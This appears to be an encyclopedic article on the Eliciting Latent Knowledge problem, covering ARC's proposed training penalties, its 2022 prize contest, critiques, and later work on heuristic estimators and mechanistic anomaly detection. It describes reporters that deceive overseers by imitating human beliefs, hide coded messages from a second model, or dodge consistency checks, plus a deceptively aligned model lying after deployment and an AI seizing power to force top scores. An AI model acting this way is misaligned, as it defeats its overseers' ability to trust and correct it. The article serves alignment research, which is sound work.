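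As an example with invented numbers, suppose people recognise ten kinds of object, and each kind's behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe. Inference and reading the cell counts take another 2,000 bits, so the human simulator takes 12,000 bits in total. The direct translator needs one bit for each cell in each pattern, plus 500 bits of instructions for finding the patterns.

| Size of each pattern | Direct translator | Human simulator | Smaller penalty |
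|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 cells | 10 × 100 + 500 = 1,500 bits | 12,000 bits | Direct translator |
| 33 × 33 cells | 10 × 1,089 + 500 = 11,390 bits | 12,000 bits | Direct translator |
| 34 × 34 cells | 10 × 1,156 + 500 = 12,060 bits | 12,000 bits | Human simulator |
| 100 × 100 cells | 10 × 10,000 + 500 = 100,500 bits | 12,000 bits | Human simulator |

If λ is 0.001 per bit, the total loss in the last row is 100.5 for the direct translator and 12 for the human simulator, so training favors the simulator. Changing λ scales both losses by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. The example keeps the human rules at a fixed length to simplify the arithmetic. Christiano and colleagues assume only that these rules grow more slowly than the patterns do, which is enough to give the simulator the lower loss eventually.

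### Penalties for computation

A penalty on computation time could still favor a human simulator over a direct translator. The translator can reuse the predictor's work, while the simulator has to do inference in the human net from the beginning. But if the predictor has 10 trillion variables, the translator may have to look at a large share of them to answer any question. The simulator's work depends mainly on the size of the human net, provided the inference is fairly easy.

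Some inferences are hard, such as quickly working out what an encrypted message says. But the predictor could not do this either, so the message would not give the direct translator an advantage. The builder needs questions that are hard for someone reasoning from the video but easy for someone who knows what happened. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever set of training questions with this property, and they found this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones.

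Another penalty depends on how late in the predictor's computation the reporter gets its information. Suppose a thief hides the theft behind a fake screen that later rips. A direct translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed that it happens, but a human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the video will ever show the rip. The penalty therefore counts the computation needed to produce every activation the reporter reads, plus the reporter's own computation. Without the second part, the reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the inputs and repeating the predictor's computation.

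This fails if people's beliefs become predictable before the facts do. For example, a very competent thief might first make sure that the camera will always show a diamond, and only then decide whether to steal it. Once the thief controls the camera, a reporter that predicts what people will believe can immediately answer "yes, the diamond is safe", while an honest reporter has to keep following what the thief does.

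### Comparing the reporter's answers

Christiano and colleagues also looked at how closely a reporter is tied to one predictor. A direct translator is like a dictionary for a particular language. It might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would be meaningless in a different predictor. A human simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it would work with many predictors. They suggested a penalty of

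log(number of predictors the reporter works with),

used together with a penalty for complexity or computation.

But a human simulator can get round this by memorising what its predictor looks like, making a quick check, and giving nonsense answers if anything is different, so that it works with only one predictor. Memorising is easy if the predictor has a short description, and even an enormous predictor can have one. The Game of Life needs only three rules however large the grid is. Christiano and colleagues did not consider the matter completely settled, because a good predictor also needs information about how the world starts out, including what the people in it are like, and that cannot be described so briefly.

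Developers could also compare a reporter's answers across many situations. A human simulator gives the answer that would seem convincing in each situation separately, which can produce strange patterns. In one of the report's examples, a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops the theft. The SmartVault has a 1% chance of stopping it, and normally a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. But some plans repeatedly access a particular memory location, which raises the chance of tampering to 49%. The predictor's calculations account for this increase. People can see the memory accesses but do not know that they matter.

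For these plans, the direct translator reports a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the SmartVault stops the thief, with the two events independent. The human simulator starts from the predictor's 50% chance that the diamond will appear safe and gives the explanation a person would, in which tampering and a successful defence are equally likely. It therefore reports about 25% for each and almost never both together, although independent events with those chances would coincide about 6% of the time. A penalty for such unexplained negative correlations would count against the simulator.

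A more elaborate bad reporter could look for correlations that people would find suspicious and adjust its answers to hide them. To do this, it has to identify where people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the whole predictor many times. The breaker proposes using a model of intermediate size instead. If the human net has size N and the predictor has size 10¹² × N, a model of size 2N might reveal enough human errors with very little computation. Christiano and colleagues said this argument was far from watertight. Some consistency check might still make honesty require much less computation than deception, because a reporter that cannot predict which other situations it will face has to keep its answers consistent across all of them.

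Another idea, rewarding a reporter for being useful to another AI system, came from entries to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) prize contest in early 2022. In the scheme described in ARC's *ELK prize results*, a second model might use the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's activations, and the reporter would earn a reward if its answers helped. A direct translator can help the second model tell a safe diamond from a perfectly faked one, but a human simulator cannot, because it gives the same answers about both.

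But a reporter can send hidden messages. It could use one wording for a theft and another for a safe diamond, and the second model could learn the code. Developers could remove differences in wording and check that the answers are consistent, but the reporter could then hide its message in answers that people can't check, such as what it says is happening on the far side of the moon. Developers could ask only about the vault, but the footage may not show whether someone has tampered with the camera. The reporter could use its answer to that question as part of the code, so the answer might not be true. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that this harder counterexample requires the extra pessimistic assumption that the reporter can encode the message efficiently.

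These difficulties can all occur together. The Alignment Research Center asked contestants to imagine a predictor that was enormous but had a short description, and whose concepts were very hard to translate. In this scenario, human beliefs were also easy to simulate, and sometimes easier to predict than the truth. A new penalty would have to favour the direct translator even under these conditions.

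### What the report left open

None of the penalties worked in the worst case, but Christiano and colleagues were not discouraged. They had first thought the core of the problem was finding any loss at all that preferred the direct translator. By the end, several of their penalties could do this in the simplest cases, and the researchers were no longer sure there was a fundamental obstacle.

One hope was that the penalties would force even a bad reporter to do some direct translation. If honest translation were the fastest way to get most of the answers, a reporter trained to be quick might learn it and then add a few dishonest shortcuts. Imitative generalisation might then find both in a form that people could use, allowing them to keep only the translation. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for this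 to work.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu were most excited about choosing between reporters based on why their answers are consistent, though they could not yet define precisely what counts as a reason. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven, and both the direct translator and the human simulator will give answers that fit this expectation. The direct translator's answers might fit because the predictor has a neuron for each of the two facts and a strong connection between them, whereas the human simulator's answers fit because it searches for a story that people would find consistent. An algorithm that could tell these reasons apart could choose the direct translator.

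The problem would be even harder if the predictor trained another model as part of its own work. Some of the knowledge would then be in that inner model, and the reporter would have to solve a smaller version of ELK to extract it. Christiano and colleagues did not know whether matching two sets of concepts was 50% of the remaining difficulty or only 5%.

ARC also assumed perfect labels for most of the argument. Collecting a billion labels without a mistake would require an error rate of about one in a billion, but for only 10,000 labels, a rate well below one in 10,000 would be enough. The report suggests throwing out or rechecking the few examples with an unusually large influence on the reporter. ARC expected that a penalty strong enough to favour honesty with perfect labels would also tolerate a few mistakes. If so, labelling mistakes would be manageable once such a penalty existed, but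 ARC had not found one.

Reading the predictor's activations directly would not avoid these difficulties. If one neuron tracks the diamond, researchers can probably find it and check how it relates to other neurons. But if the diamond's representation is a very complicated function of the whole network, many different interpretations may fit, including some where the structure researchers are looking for comes from the interpretation rather than the network. Researchers would need rules for choosing between them, and these would serve the same purpose as the penalties.

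If someone has to use a powerful AI system before the problem is solved, the report recommends training many reporters with different data and penalties, and treating a plan as suspect if even one of them reports tampering. A single alarm matters because a reporter that goes wrong will probably repeat what a person would have believed. Christiano and colleagues thought this approach might work for ordinary cases of ELK but would almost certainly fail for large models that do their own internal optimisation.

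### Why they wanted a worst-case solution

Christiano and colleagues saw two main reasons people were optimistic about AI alignment. Some expected honest answers to come easily in practice. Others expected weaker AI systems, whose work people could still check, to help solve the problem before stronger ones arrived. The report does not rule out either possibility, but Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on them, especially if AI progress was fast or countries and companies failed to coordinate.

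The report also sets out a larger plan in which ELK is the missing part. Its deliberately silly example is an AI system called Cakey, which learns by baking cakes and getting a score for each one. Once Cakey is clever enough, it seizes power and forces everybody to give it top marks. To avoid this, developers would try to obtain Cakey's knowledge without training a system to pursue high scores. They would search for instructions that a person could follow, with AI help, to bake equally good cakes. The instructions might include a model of the world that nobody can understand, and ELK would extract facts from it, such as whether people are alive. People could then use those facts to score possible futures and train a new AI system on the scores.

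To give these scores, people could ask about the next 24 hours and choose the future version of themselves they would most trust to make the next choice. The AI system would predict whom that future self would choose, then repeat the prediction through a long chain of people who understood more and more. Christiano and colleagues admitted that every step of the plan had unsolved problems, but they believed that much of the plan's difficulty lay in ELK.

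The authors did not all agree on the chances of success. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK was possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change how they saw the problem. The authors thought the search was worthwhile even if it failed, because experimenters would learn what to measure and watch for from a clear account of where the best strategies fail.

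## Prizes, proposals and criticism, 2022

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered the public prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ELK training strategies. A strategy could win $5,000 without solving ELK if it survived every counterexample ARC had already described, so that defeating it would require a new one. The full $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. Whenever ARC posted a new counterexample in the comments, later entries had to survive it too. ARC also paid $11,000 to four people for proposals they had made before the contest.

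ARC said a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute. The post *Consider trying the ELK contest* described it as mostly a way for ARC to find researchers to hire. At the time, ARC consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people submitted 30 proposals before 14 January, and that eight of them shared $70,000. The contest had received 197 proposals by the time it ended in February. ARC awarded $274,000 in all, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won $50,000, and ARC published a counterexample to every winning family of proposals.

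### Better evidence for the people judging

Several of the earliest proposals tried to help people notice tampering. The Alignment Research Center had already answered some of them in December 2021, including one based on imaginary sensors. A model would learn to predict a sensor's readings from a description of the sensor, and people would then have it predict the readings of sensors that had never been installed. But in training, every description belongs to a real sensor. If the model can detect that a sensor does not exist, it may treat the description as just a strange entry that someone typed into the dataset, and its prediction may have little to do with the vault.

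People could also ask an AI assistant to design an experiment, such as X-raying the room. But an experiment can itself tamper with the cameras and produce alarming footage from a vault where nothing is wrong. Developers might therefore count the steps needed to produce alarming footage, expecting fewer if someone has already tampered. ARC imagined a system that spends 10N + 100 steps tampering and needs N steps to undo it. Tampering that takes 200 steps can be undone in 10, which would look suspicious. Tampering that takes 3,100 steps needs 300 to undo, more than the 200 needed to tamper with an untouched vault, so the worst-affected vault could look safer than an untouched one.

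A third idea was to compare a suspicious plan with similar plans in which people can see the tampering. ARC replied that some plans might be too brittle for this. A system could begin by installing a device that cuts power to its motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Changing one of those actions to make the tampering visible would only cut the power.

Some contest entrants proposed training a model on the judgements of increasingly careful people, hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. The Alignment Research Center pointed out that the model might instead learn to imitate someone slightly more careful than anyone in the training data, who would still miss some tampering. Other entrants proposed training in simulated worlds where the right answers are known. This would require a wide range of simulations that closely resemble the real world, and a reporter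 that was honest in the simulations might not be honest outside them.

### Restricting what the reporter sees

A human simulator needs information about what the footage will show, while a direct translator needs information about what will actually happen. Several prizewinners tried to exploit this difference by penalising a reporter for reading too many of the predictor's activations.

If the reporter can choose which activations to read in each scene, it will sometimes need fewer to work out what a person will believe than to work out the truth. Developers could instead give it a fixed set of activations for each question, but this fails if the predictor stores facts about the world as a list of sentences in the order it infers them, because the sentence about the diamond then has no fixed place. Random sets also fail if simulating a person's beliefs takes far fewer activations than translating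 the predictor's knowledge, because almost any set big enough for an honest answer will also be big enough for a dishonest one.

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer won a prize for proposing to compress the predictor's state before it reaches the reporter. The compressed version would hold enough information to answer many questions but not to reconstruct the footage, so the reporter could not easily compute what a person would see. ARC's counterexample puts the human simulator inside the compressor. The compressor predicts how probable a person would consider each possible set of answers, and assigns the shortest codes to the most probable sets. These codes would reproduce all the person's mistakes, yet no honest scheme could produce shorter ones.

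Doing that naively would take an enormous amount of computation, because even 40 yes-or-no questions have about a trillion possible sets of answers. ARC admitted that its counterexample might not be feasible and that compression did seem to make a bad reporter's job harder. It expected that, in practice, the best compressor would translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others.

### Checking how the answers change

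Sam Marks won a prize for the idea that developers could penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's activations change only a little. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen in front of the camera, taking one second the first time, half a second the next, then a quarter, and so on. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. Almost nothing about the theft has changed since the ninth attempt, so a direct translator gives nearly the same answers, but a human simulator switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe".

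But a small change in the activations may represent a large change in the world. For example, if a predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" can reverse a fact. A direct translator would then have to change its answer abruptly and incur the penalty, while a human simulator might not.

Abram Demski proposed using the reporter to edit the predictor. Developers would look for the smallest change to the predictor's activations that turned the reporter's answer from "the diamond is there" to "the diamond is gone". They would then rerun the later parts of the predictor and ask the reporter more questions, and a person would judge whether the new answers made sense together.

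A bad reporter could pass by checking one spot in the activations. When the spot looks normal, the reporter simulates a person watching the footage. When someone has altered the spot, it treats the alteration as a coded instruction, such as "suppose the diamond were gone", and gives the answers a person would give on that assumption. Altering one spot is a very small edit, so the search for the smallest edit finds it, and all the answers look plausible.

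The largest group of winners proposed rewarding reporters for being useful to another AI system, which led to the hidden messages that ARC described. *ELK contest submission*, by Victoria Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, suggested a version in which the model has to make its own predictions from the reporter's output. A human simulator would lose more of the model's knowledge, so the predictions would be less accurate.

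In a related proposal, the predictor passes its description of the world to a helper that reasons well in human terms, then uses the helper's conclusions. The Alignment Research Center argued that an inaccurate description could still get the predictor useful help. It imagined a reporter that describes a fictitious computer in the corner of the room, running whatever calculation the predictor needs, and makes its result seem important. The helper would work out the result, which would be very useful to the predictor even though the description had almost nothing to do with the vault.

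### Honest from the start

Another winning proposal started with a weak predictor, for which honest translation might be the simplest way to answer. Developers would then train a series of slightly stronger predictors, updating the reporter each time and penalising only the size of the update. Switching to a human simulator always requires some minimum change to the reporter, so if the update needed to keep translating honestly is small enough, the penalty should favour it. ARC noted that many machine-learning researchers were optimistic for much the same reason, expecting models that become honest early in training to stay honest.

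The counterexample is a predictor that starts to use a second method of forecasting. In the Game of Life, a predictor that tracked individual cells might also start tracking gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. The new method may contribute very little to the forecast at first, but the reporter immediately needs a new translation for it. Adding a human simulator for that part could be simpler than learning the translation. The reporter would then be honest or dishonest depending on how the predictor stored a fact, and its owner would find this hard to notice.

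### Would a solution prove too much?

Flint, Shimi and Miles (2022), in *Implications of automated ontology identification*, argued that a fully automatic solution to ELK would have implausible consequences. They considered a reporter for one yes-or-no question, trained on easy cases that people can answer perfectly. Their first condition was safety: the reporter must never say yes when the true answer is no, though it may wrongly say no. The second was generalisation: it must say yes in at least one case outside the easy set. A training method that always met both conditions could extend itself:

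1. Train a reporter on the easy cases.
2. Find new cases where it says yes. These answers must be right, so add the cases to the easy set.
3. Train a new predictor and reporter on the larger set, and repeat.

If a suitable predictor exists at every stage, the process continues until it covers every case. A limited set of easy examples would then determine the answer in even the strangest situations. Flint, Shimi and Miles doubted this because people extend their concepts according to what they value. At a paragliding event, for example, organisers distinguished licensed from unlicensed pilots until an experienced foreign pilot arrived without a local licence. The organisers could reasonably classify the newcomer in several ways, and they chose according to their goals.

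The comments on the post include a sharper example, in which a robot surgeon turns a dog into its mirror image. Every organ works, but the dog starves because it cannot digest any food on Earth. Nobody would mind if a diamond were mirrored in the same way. Miles (2022), in *Robert Miles's Shortform*, claimed more generally that a dataset of purely factual questions does not contain the values needed to tell such cases apart.

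Flint, Shimi and Miles had no formal proof of impossibility and had not shown that the process would ever reach every case. One commenter described a reporter for written articles that learns in each round to ignore one more blank space at the end. It would keep improving forever without learning to judge a difficult article. Another commenter said the paradox came from treating the reporter's guesses as being as certain as the original labels. If confidence fell with each round, the process would fade out on its own.

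Others replied that ELK covers only unambiguous questions. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" about the mirror-image dog, and the dog's owner could choose plans for which the answer is a clear yes, without needing an answer for every imaginable arrangement of atoms. This reply answers the objection for the SmartVault, since a stolen diamond is gone on any reasonable extension of the concept. The reporter would still have to recognise when a case had become ambiguous, and Flint, Shimi and Miles thought this too required knowing what people value.

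*Is ELK enough?* describes a different problem, in which the predictor computes only what its predictions require. Suppose a plan builds a second AI system that could replace the sensors' view of the world with a simulation. The predictor can forecast the footage by reusing its model of a diamond in a room, without computing whether the replacement ever happens. Asked whether the sensors are showing a simulation, even a direct translator might answer no. The owner would have to ask about an earlier step, such as whether the plan builds a system that could tamper with the sensors. Such a reporter passes ARC's test for honesty, because the predictor contains no better answer, but the owner could still lose the diamond.

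### Soares and the sharp left turn

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised ELK along with several other research plans. He expected that an AI system's abilities would suddenly spread to many new domains but its good behaviour would not, which he called the sharp left turn.

Soares argued that the new abilities might not come from gradient descent, much as human technology built up through culture rather than genes. Developers might then be unable to correct the system by further training, and its concepts might become unreadable to the reporter just then. He compared this to a researcher scanning animals' brains throughout evolution, who might understand vision quite well up to the primates but lose track when one species invented language and abstract mathematics. A reporter that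 could still read the system's concepts would have to be extremely capable itself, and developers would need some way to keep it honest through the same jump in ability.

Christiano answered that he often thought about abilities that arise in other ways, such as when a system searches internally for hypotheses. He thought the point about unreadable concepts either repeated the first point or amounted to a claim that ELK might be unsolvable, without explaining why. He found the discussion too vague to help, though he granted that Soares could reasonably say the same about ARC's hopes for a solution. ARC's report had left unsolved the case of a predictor that trains an inner model. If Soares's argument is right, that case is far more important than the vault with a fixed predictor, but the argument depends on his forecast of a sudden jump.

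### Doubts about the worst case

ARC told contestants that its failure cases might or might not occur in practice. One entrant, reviewing the report later, would have preferred to rank proposals by how much they reduced the chance of failure, and wondered what ARC would do if advanced AI were only two years away. A commenter on the results argued that a method can single out the honest reporter only by exploiting some structure in the model, and that ARC ruled this out by requiring a method that worked for every model.

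Some entrants earned honourable mentions for an idea that ARC disputed. They suggested that a human simulator could be detected because it would be easy to adapt to other predictions about people. ARC replied that training might produce a human simulator too scrambled to adapt. Its extreme example was indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that could make a program's code useless for anything except running it.

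A commenter objected that the technique required an absurd amount of computing resources. In 2017, scrambling a function that only checks whether 32 inputs are all true had taken 23.5 minutes and produced an 11.6-gigabyte program. ARC answered that scrambling should multiply the resources a program needs by a fixed factor, whereas the breaker could make the gap between an honest translator and a human simulator arbitrarily large. Large networks are also hard to read even when nobody has trained them to be unreadable. The commenter accepted the counterexample under the contest's rules but still expected the people reading the network to win in practice. ARC's counterexample does not address that practical question, which matters more for a developer choosing a method.

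Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explained the problem to general readers. He warned that many of ARC's objections would seem speculative or bizarre, because ARC wanted a method whose failure would require as many pessimistic assumptions as possible. He began with the example of a language model that generates the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Developers who correct it with examples about superstitions might train it to label every danger a superstition, including sticking a fork in an electrical socket.

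His version of the SmartVault differs from ARC's in an important part of the training. His whole system learns from rewards for footage of a safe diamond, so a successful trick with a photograph trains it to help thieves. ARC's predictor learns only to forecast footage, so nothing in its own training rewards it for fooling people.

### What ARC took from the contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was pleased with the number and quality of the entries, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. Most, however, explored approaches it had already considered, and the proposals converged more than it had expected. In April 2022 Xu, whom Alexander quotes, wrote that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a "simple trick" but had not revealed a core obstruction. He put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at maybe one in three. He wrote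 that ARC would probably not settle for an easier version until it found a fundamental reason why the original was impossible.

ARC had advised contestants to "open up the black box" and make the loss depend on a model's structure. Many winners did, using measures such as the number of activations a reporter reads or the size of an edit to the predictor. For each measure, ARC could describe a bad reporter that scored well. The measures did not capture why a reporter gave the answers it did. Christiano, Cotra and Xu had already picked out explaining those answers as their most exciting direction in December. In his replies to Soares, Christiano said ARC was trying to write down algorithms that would solve ELK using "heuristic arguments", which are weaker than proofs, and then looking for cases where the algorithms failed. ARC's next blog post after the contest results announced a paper on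 a problem in formalising such arguments, which ARC called central to its approach to ELK.

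## The turn to explanations and anomaly detection, late 2022

A bad reporter could get around every penalty ARC had considered, so during 2022 ARC moved almost all its effort to studying the reasons behind consistent answers, as Christiano and colleagues had hoped to do. It also started from the predictor instead of the reporter, asking why the predictor forecasts that a diamond will appear on the screen.

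A predictor may forecast that a diamond will stay on camera because training made it match reality, where diamonds tend to stay put. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from November 2022, Christiano wanted to explain the forecast from the trained predictor's weights and input alone, which should be possible because they determine everything it does. A simple predictor might model lasting objects, one of which is a diamond. A more complex one might simulate light bouncing off atoms that stay in place. If a thief faked the footage, either predictor would forecast the diamond's image through a different process. An algorithm that could check whether the usual explanation holds could therefore catch the theft without anyone labeling such cases.

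### The presumption of independence

Nobody could hope to prove that diamonds stay put in a predictor that simulates atoms. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, therefore studied a weaker kind of reasoning that mathematicians already use informally. If nobody knows how two quantities are related, treat them as unrelated until an argument points out a connection. For average values, this means

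𝔼[XY] = 𝔼[X] × 𝔼[Y].

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability about 1/(ln N)². Between 10,000 and 10,100 that is roughly 1 in 100, so there should be about one pair. The expected number of pairs keeps growing with N, so there should be infinitely many. This is the twin prime conjecture, which was still open in early September 2026. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录* (2026), the best result by then was a proof by OpenAI's GPT-6 that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart.

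The same reasoning wrongly predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. One number in every such pair is even, so 2 and 3 are the only example. The estimate gave the false conclusion a probability of 1 because its probabilities account for chance but not for a connection that nobody has noticed yet.

Some connections are much harder to spot. The equation a³ + b³ = c³ has no solutions in positive whole numbers, but if cubes and sums of two cubes were unrelated, we would expect about three solutions among numbers up to a million and infinitely many in all. Chance alone would leave no solutions up to a million about 5% of the time, but the actual reason is algebraic. Every large solution comes from a smaller one by a fixed formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are no large ones either. Taking this into account lowers the estimated probability of a solution from 1 to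 0.

The simple estimate usually does better than this. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions, but the presumption of independence predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread. A counterexample was found in 1988, and in the smallest solution d is 422,481. Christiano, Neyman and Xu took a random sample of Wikipedia's articles on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned readers not to take the figure too seriously, since they had no formal standard and were judging their own arguments.

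### Estimators and proof checkers

A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and returns "true", "false" or "no verdict". Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted a similar program for weaker arguments, which they called a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity and any number of arguments about it, and always returns a best guess, even with no arguments. One valid proof settles a question permanently, but heuristic arguments can conflict, so the estimator has to combine them, and a new argument can overturn its estimate.

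Take an AND gate, which outputs 1 if both its inputs, A and B, are 1, and otherwise outputs 0. Its output is the product AB. Suppose each input is 1 half the time. Write Ẽ for the estimator's guess and π for an argument showing that A and B are always equal. Then

- Ẽ(AB) = ½ × ½ = ¼ with no arguments, because the estimator presumes that A and B are independent;
- Ẽ(AB, π) = Ẽ(A) = ½, because if B equals A then AB = A × A = A.

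An argument that B is always the opposite of A would instead lower the estimate to 0. In a larger circuit, the estimator could work through the gates in order, but errors build up if it misses a connection. For one three-input circuit in the paper, presuming independence at every gate gives 30/64, or just under a half. The true answer is a quarter, because two of the gates share an input.

The paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have:

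1. The estimate of a constant is that constant.
2. Estimates add up, so that Ẽ(aX + bY) = aẼ(X) + bẼ(Y) for any constants a and b.
3. If there is a proof that X is at least 0, a matching heuristic argument keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
4. An irrelevant argument changes nothing.
5. Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
6. If no argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related, then Ẽ(XY) = Ẽ(X) × Ẽ(Y).

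An estimator can easily lack some of these. For example, it could always guess the midpoint between the best proven upper and lower bounds. If nobody can prove anything more about A and B, this estimator guesses ½ for "both are 1" and for each of the other three combinations. The four guesses add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one of the combinations must occur.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no estimator with all six properties. They stated the fourth and sixth only informally, because nobody had defined "irrelevant" or "related". Their best estimator tracks chosen correlations through a circuit but often gives probabilities below 0 or above 1. Later formal work, such as *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), added the requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors.

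They did not require every valid argument to improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the estimator guesses 0 for their sum. A proof that A is +1 moves the guess to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the guess worse. Someone could mislead the estimator by choosing arguments selectively. Good arguments were therefore meant to be robust, meaning that once the estimator had received a strong case for the usual estimate of the number of twin primes, no selection of further arguments should move it far from that estimate.

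### Why random tests are not enough

Developers can estimate what a model does without any argument, by running it on random inputs. If a circuit outputs 1 on all of a thousand random inputs, it almost certainly outputs 1 nearly all the time. Christiano, Neyman and Xu accepted that such testing is more convincing than a heuristic argument, which may have missed something. But random tests do not show why the circuit outputs 1. They work just as well on a deliberately scrambled program, whereas an efficient proof would require unscrambling it.

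The authors' intuition was that a heuristic argument can explain why a result holds, as a proof does, but without the certainty. They could not formally define how such an explanation differs from testing a sample of inputs. Randomness alone doesn't account for the difference, since a fixed list of random-looking inputs explains no more than a random one. ELK depends on this difference because counting how often the footage shows a diamond doesn't reveal whether the camera is filming a diamond or a photograph of one.

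The paper's example of fifteen billiard balls shows why ARC did not ask for proofs. The balls start at random positions on the left half of a frictionless table, all moving at the same speed in random directions. Following every possible collision is infeasible. But if one assumes the balls are independent, one can track the probabilities for a single ball and find that after 20 seconds it is almost equally likely to be on either side. The same method would work for 10²⁰ gas molecules, but it would give completely wrong answers if complex life evolved in the system, so proving the estimate would require proving that such life is rare there. A heuristic explanation, as ARC used the term, leaves such possibilities open until somebody points one out.

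### Flagging an abnormal reason

Christiano proposed using such explanations to solve ELK by mechanistic anomaly detection, which for the SmartVault would work like this:

1. Collect scenes in which the camera shows the diamond and the diamond is really there.
2. Explain, from the predictor's weights, why its forecasts for these scenes so often show a steady diamond that looks right from every angle.
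3. When a new plan leads to a forecast of a diamond on the screen, check whether the same explanation covers it.
4. If it does not, treat the plan as suspect.

Suppose the explanation is that light reaches the camera from atoms that stay in place. If a thief tapes a photograph over the lens, the light no longer comes from those atoms, so the explanation fails even though the footage is perfect. It also fails if the thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. It would fail even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom, because atoms normally stay in place by resisting small disturbances, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to put everything back. Christiano thought it plausible to say that a thief had not stolen the diamond if the thief's actions left the normal explanation intact.

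This method looks for unusual processing rather than the unusual inputs that ordinary anomaly detection looks for, so it could flag an ordinary-looking scene or pass a strange one.

In a real predictor the explanation would have many parts, and one might be tampering, because a good predictor assigns tampering a small probability even in ordinary scenes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that diamonds staying put account for 99.99% of the diamonds in the training forecasts and tampering accounts for 0.01%. The developers don't need to know which part describes tampering, as long as they are confident that all the bad reasons together make up less than 0.1%. They accept any selection of parts that covers at least 99.9% of the training forecasts. For each new plan, they look for an acceptable selection that fails to cover it. If the plan involves tampering, they can leave tampering out and still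 cover 99.99% of the training forecasts, so they flag the plan. If the diamond stays where it is, they cannot leave that part out, so the plan passes.

This method will sometimes raise false alarms. Suppose a billion equally important mechanisms kept diamonds steady on the screen, and the developers allowed a billionth of the effect to go unexplained. Their explanation could then omit any one mechanism, and the method could flag an innocent scene that relied on it. Christiano considered such errors manageable. He was more worried about a SmartVault trained only on nights when nobody tried to break in. If it later stopped a thief with a clever trap, the diamond would be safe for a new reason, and the method might flag the trap just as it would flag a photograph over the lens. In a comment on his post, Vaniver argued that in the typical important case, people want things done for unusual reasons.

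A second sensor might help. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate. In training, the camera and the plate agree because both depend on the diamond being there. That is still why they agree if a trap stops the thief, but not if the thief fools each sensor separately. The developers would accept only explanations that cover the usual agreement in training, the new camera reading and the new plate reading, and look for one that does not cover the agreement between the two new readings. If a trap stopped the thief, there should be none, because any explanation of the readings has to include the safe diamond, which also explains why they agree. If the thief fooled both sensors, an explanation could include "tampering changes the camera" and "tampering changes the plate" but leave out the fact that the thief made the readings match. ARC thought this looked plausible for the simple explanations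 it was working with, but mostly put it aside until it knew more about what explanations would look like.

Christiano hoped the method would also catch deceptive alignment. He imagined a model that chooses the outputs it expects to lead to the most paperclips. During training it predicts videos accurately to survive, and after deployment it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion. An anomaly detector might flag the false answers because they vary with the model's strategy, whereas its outputs in training varied with its beliefs about the videos. Developers could then shut the system down and retrain it on that case, unless even a short shutdown would be catastrophic or nobody could supply the right answer.

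He also suggested tests for experimenters, because he thought existing models posed hard problems in anomaly detection but not hard cases of ELK. In one, somebody trains a model to misbehave when an input contains a secret trigger, and the defender has to recognise such inputs as they arrive. In another, a language model writes a story in which a character gets a fact wrong. The error may come from a gap in the model's knowledge, or the model may have the right fact and be portraying a character who doesn't. Other researchers took up similar tests in the next few years, though ARC now lists anomaly detection as an "optional" part of its own plan.

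### Was that a glider?

In December 2022, *Finding gliders in the game of life* (Christiano, 2022) worked through a small case in which scientists observe the Game of Life through two sensors, A and B, placed 25 cells apart along a diagonal. Each sensor detects a live cell on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were unrelated, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of time steps, but it does so on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists suspect that something travels from A to B and call it a glider, but they have never seen one and do not know the rules of the grid.

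They train a model that reproduces the sensor readings. Inside, it fills a large grid at random with 10% of the cells alive, runs the rules for 1,000 steps and reports the two sensor cells. An argument that presumes every cell is independent predicts no link between A and B. A better one adds a few facts about the model:

- The five cells of a glider appear in the starting grid about 0.004% of the time, counting each possible position separately.
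- The cells in the glider's path are probably empty.
- If so, the glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it reaches B 100 steps after A.

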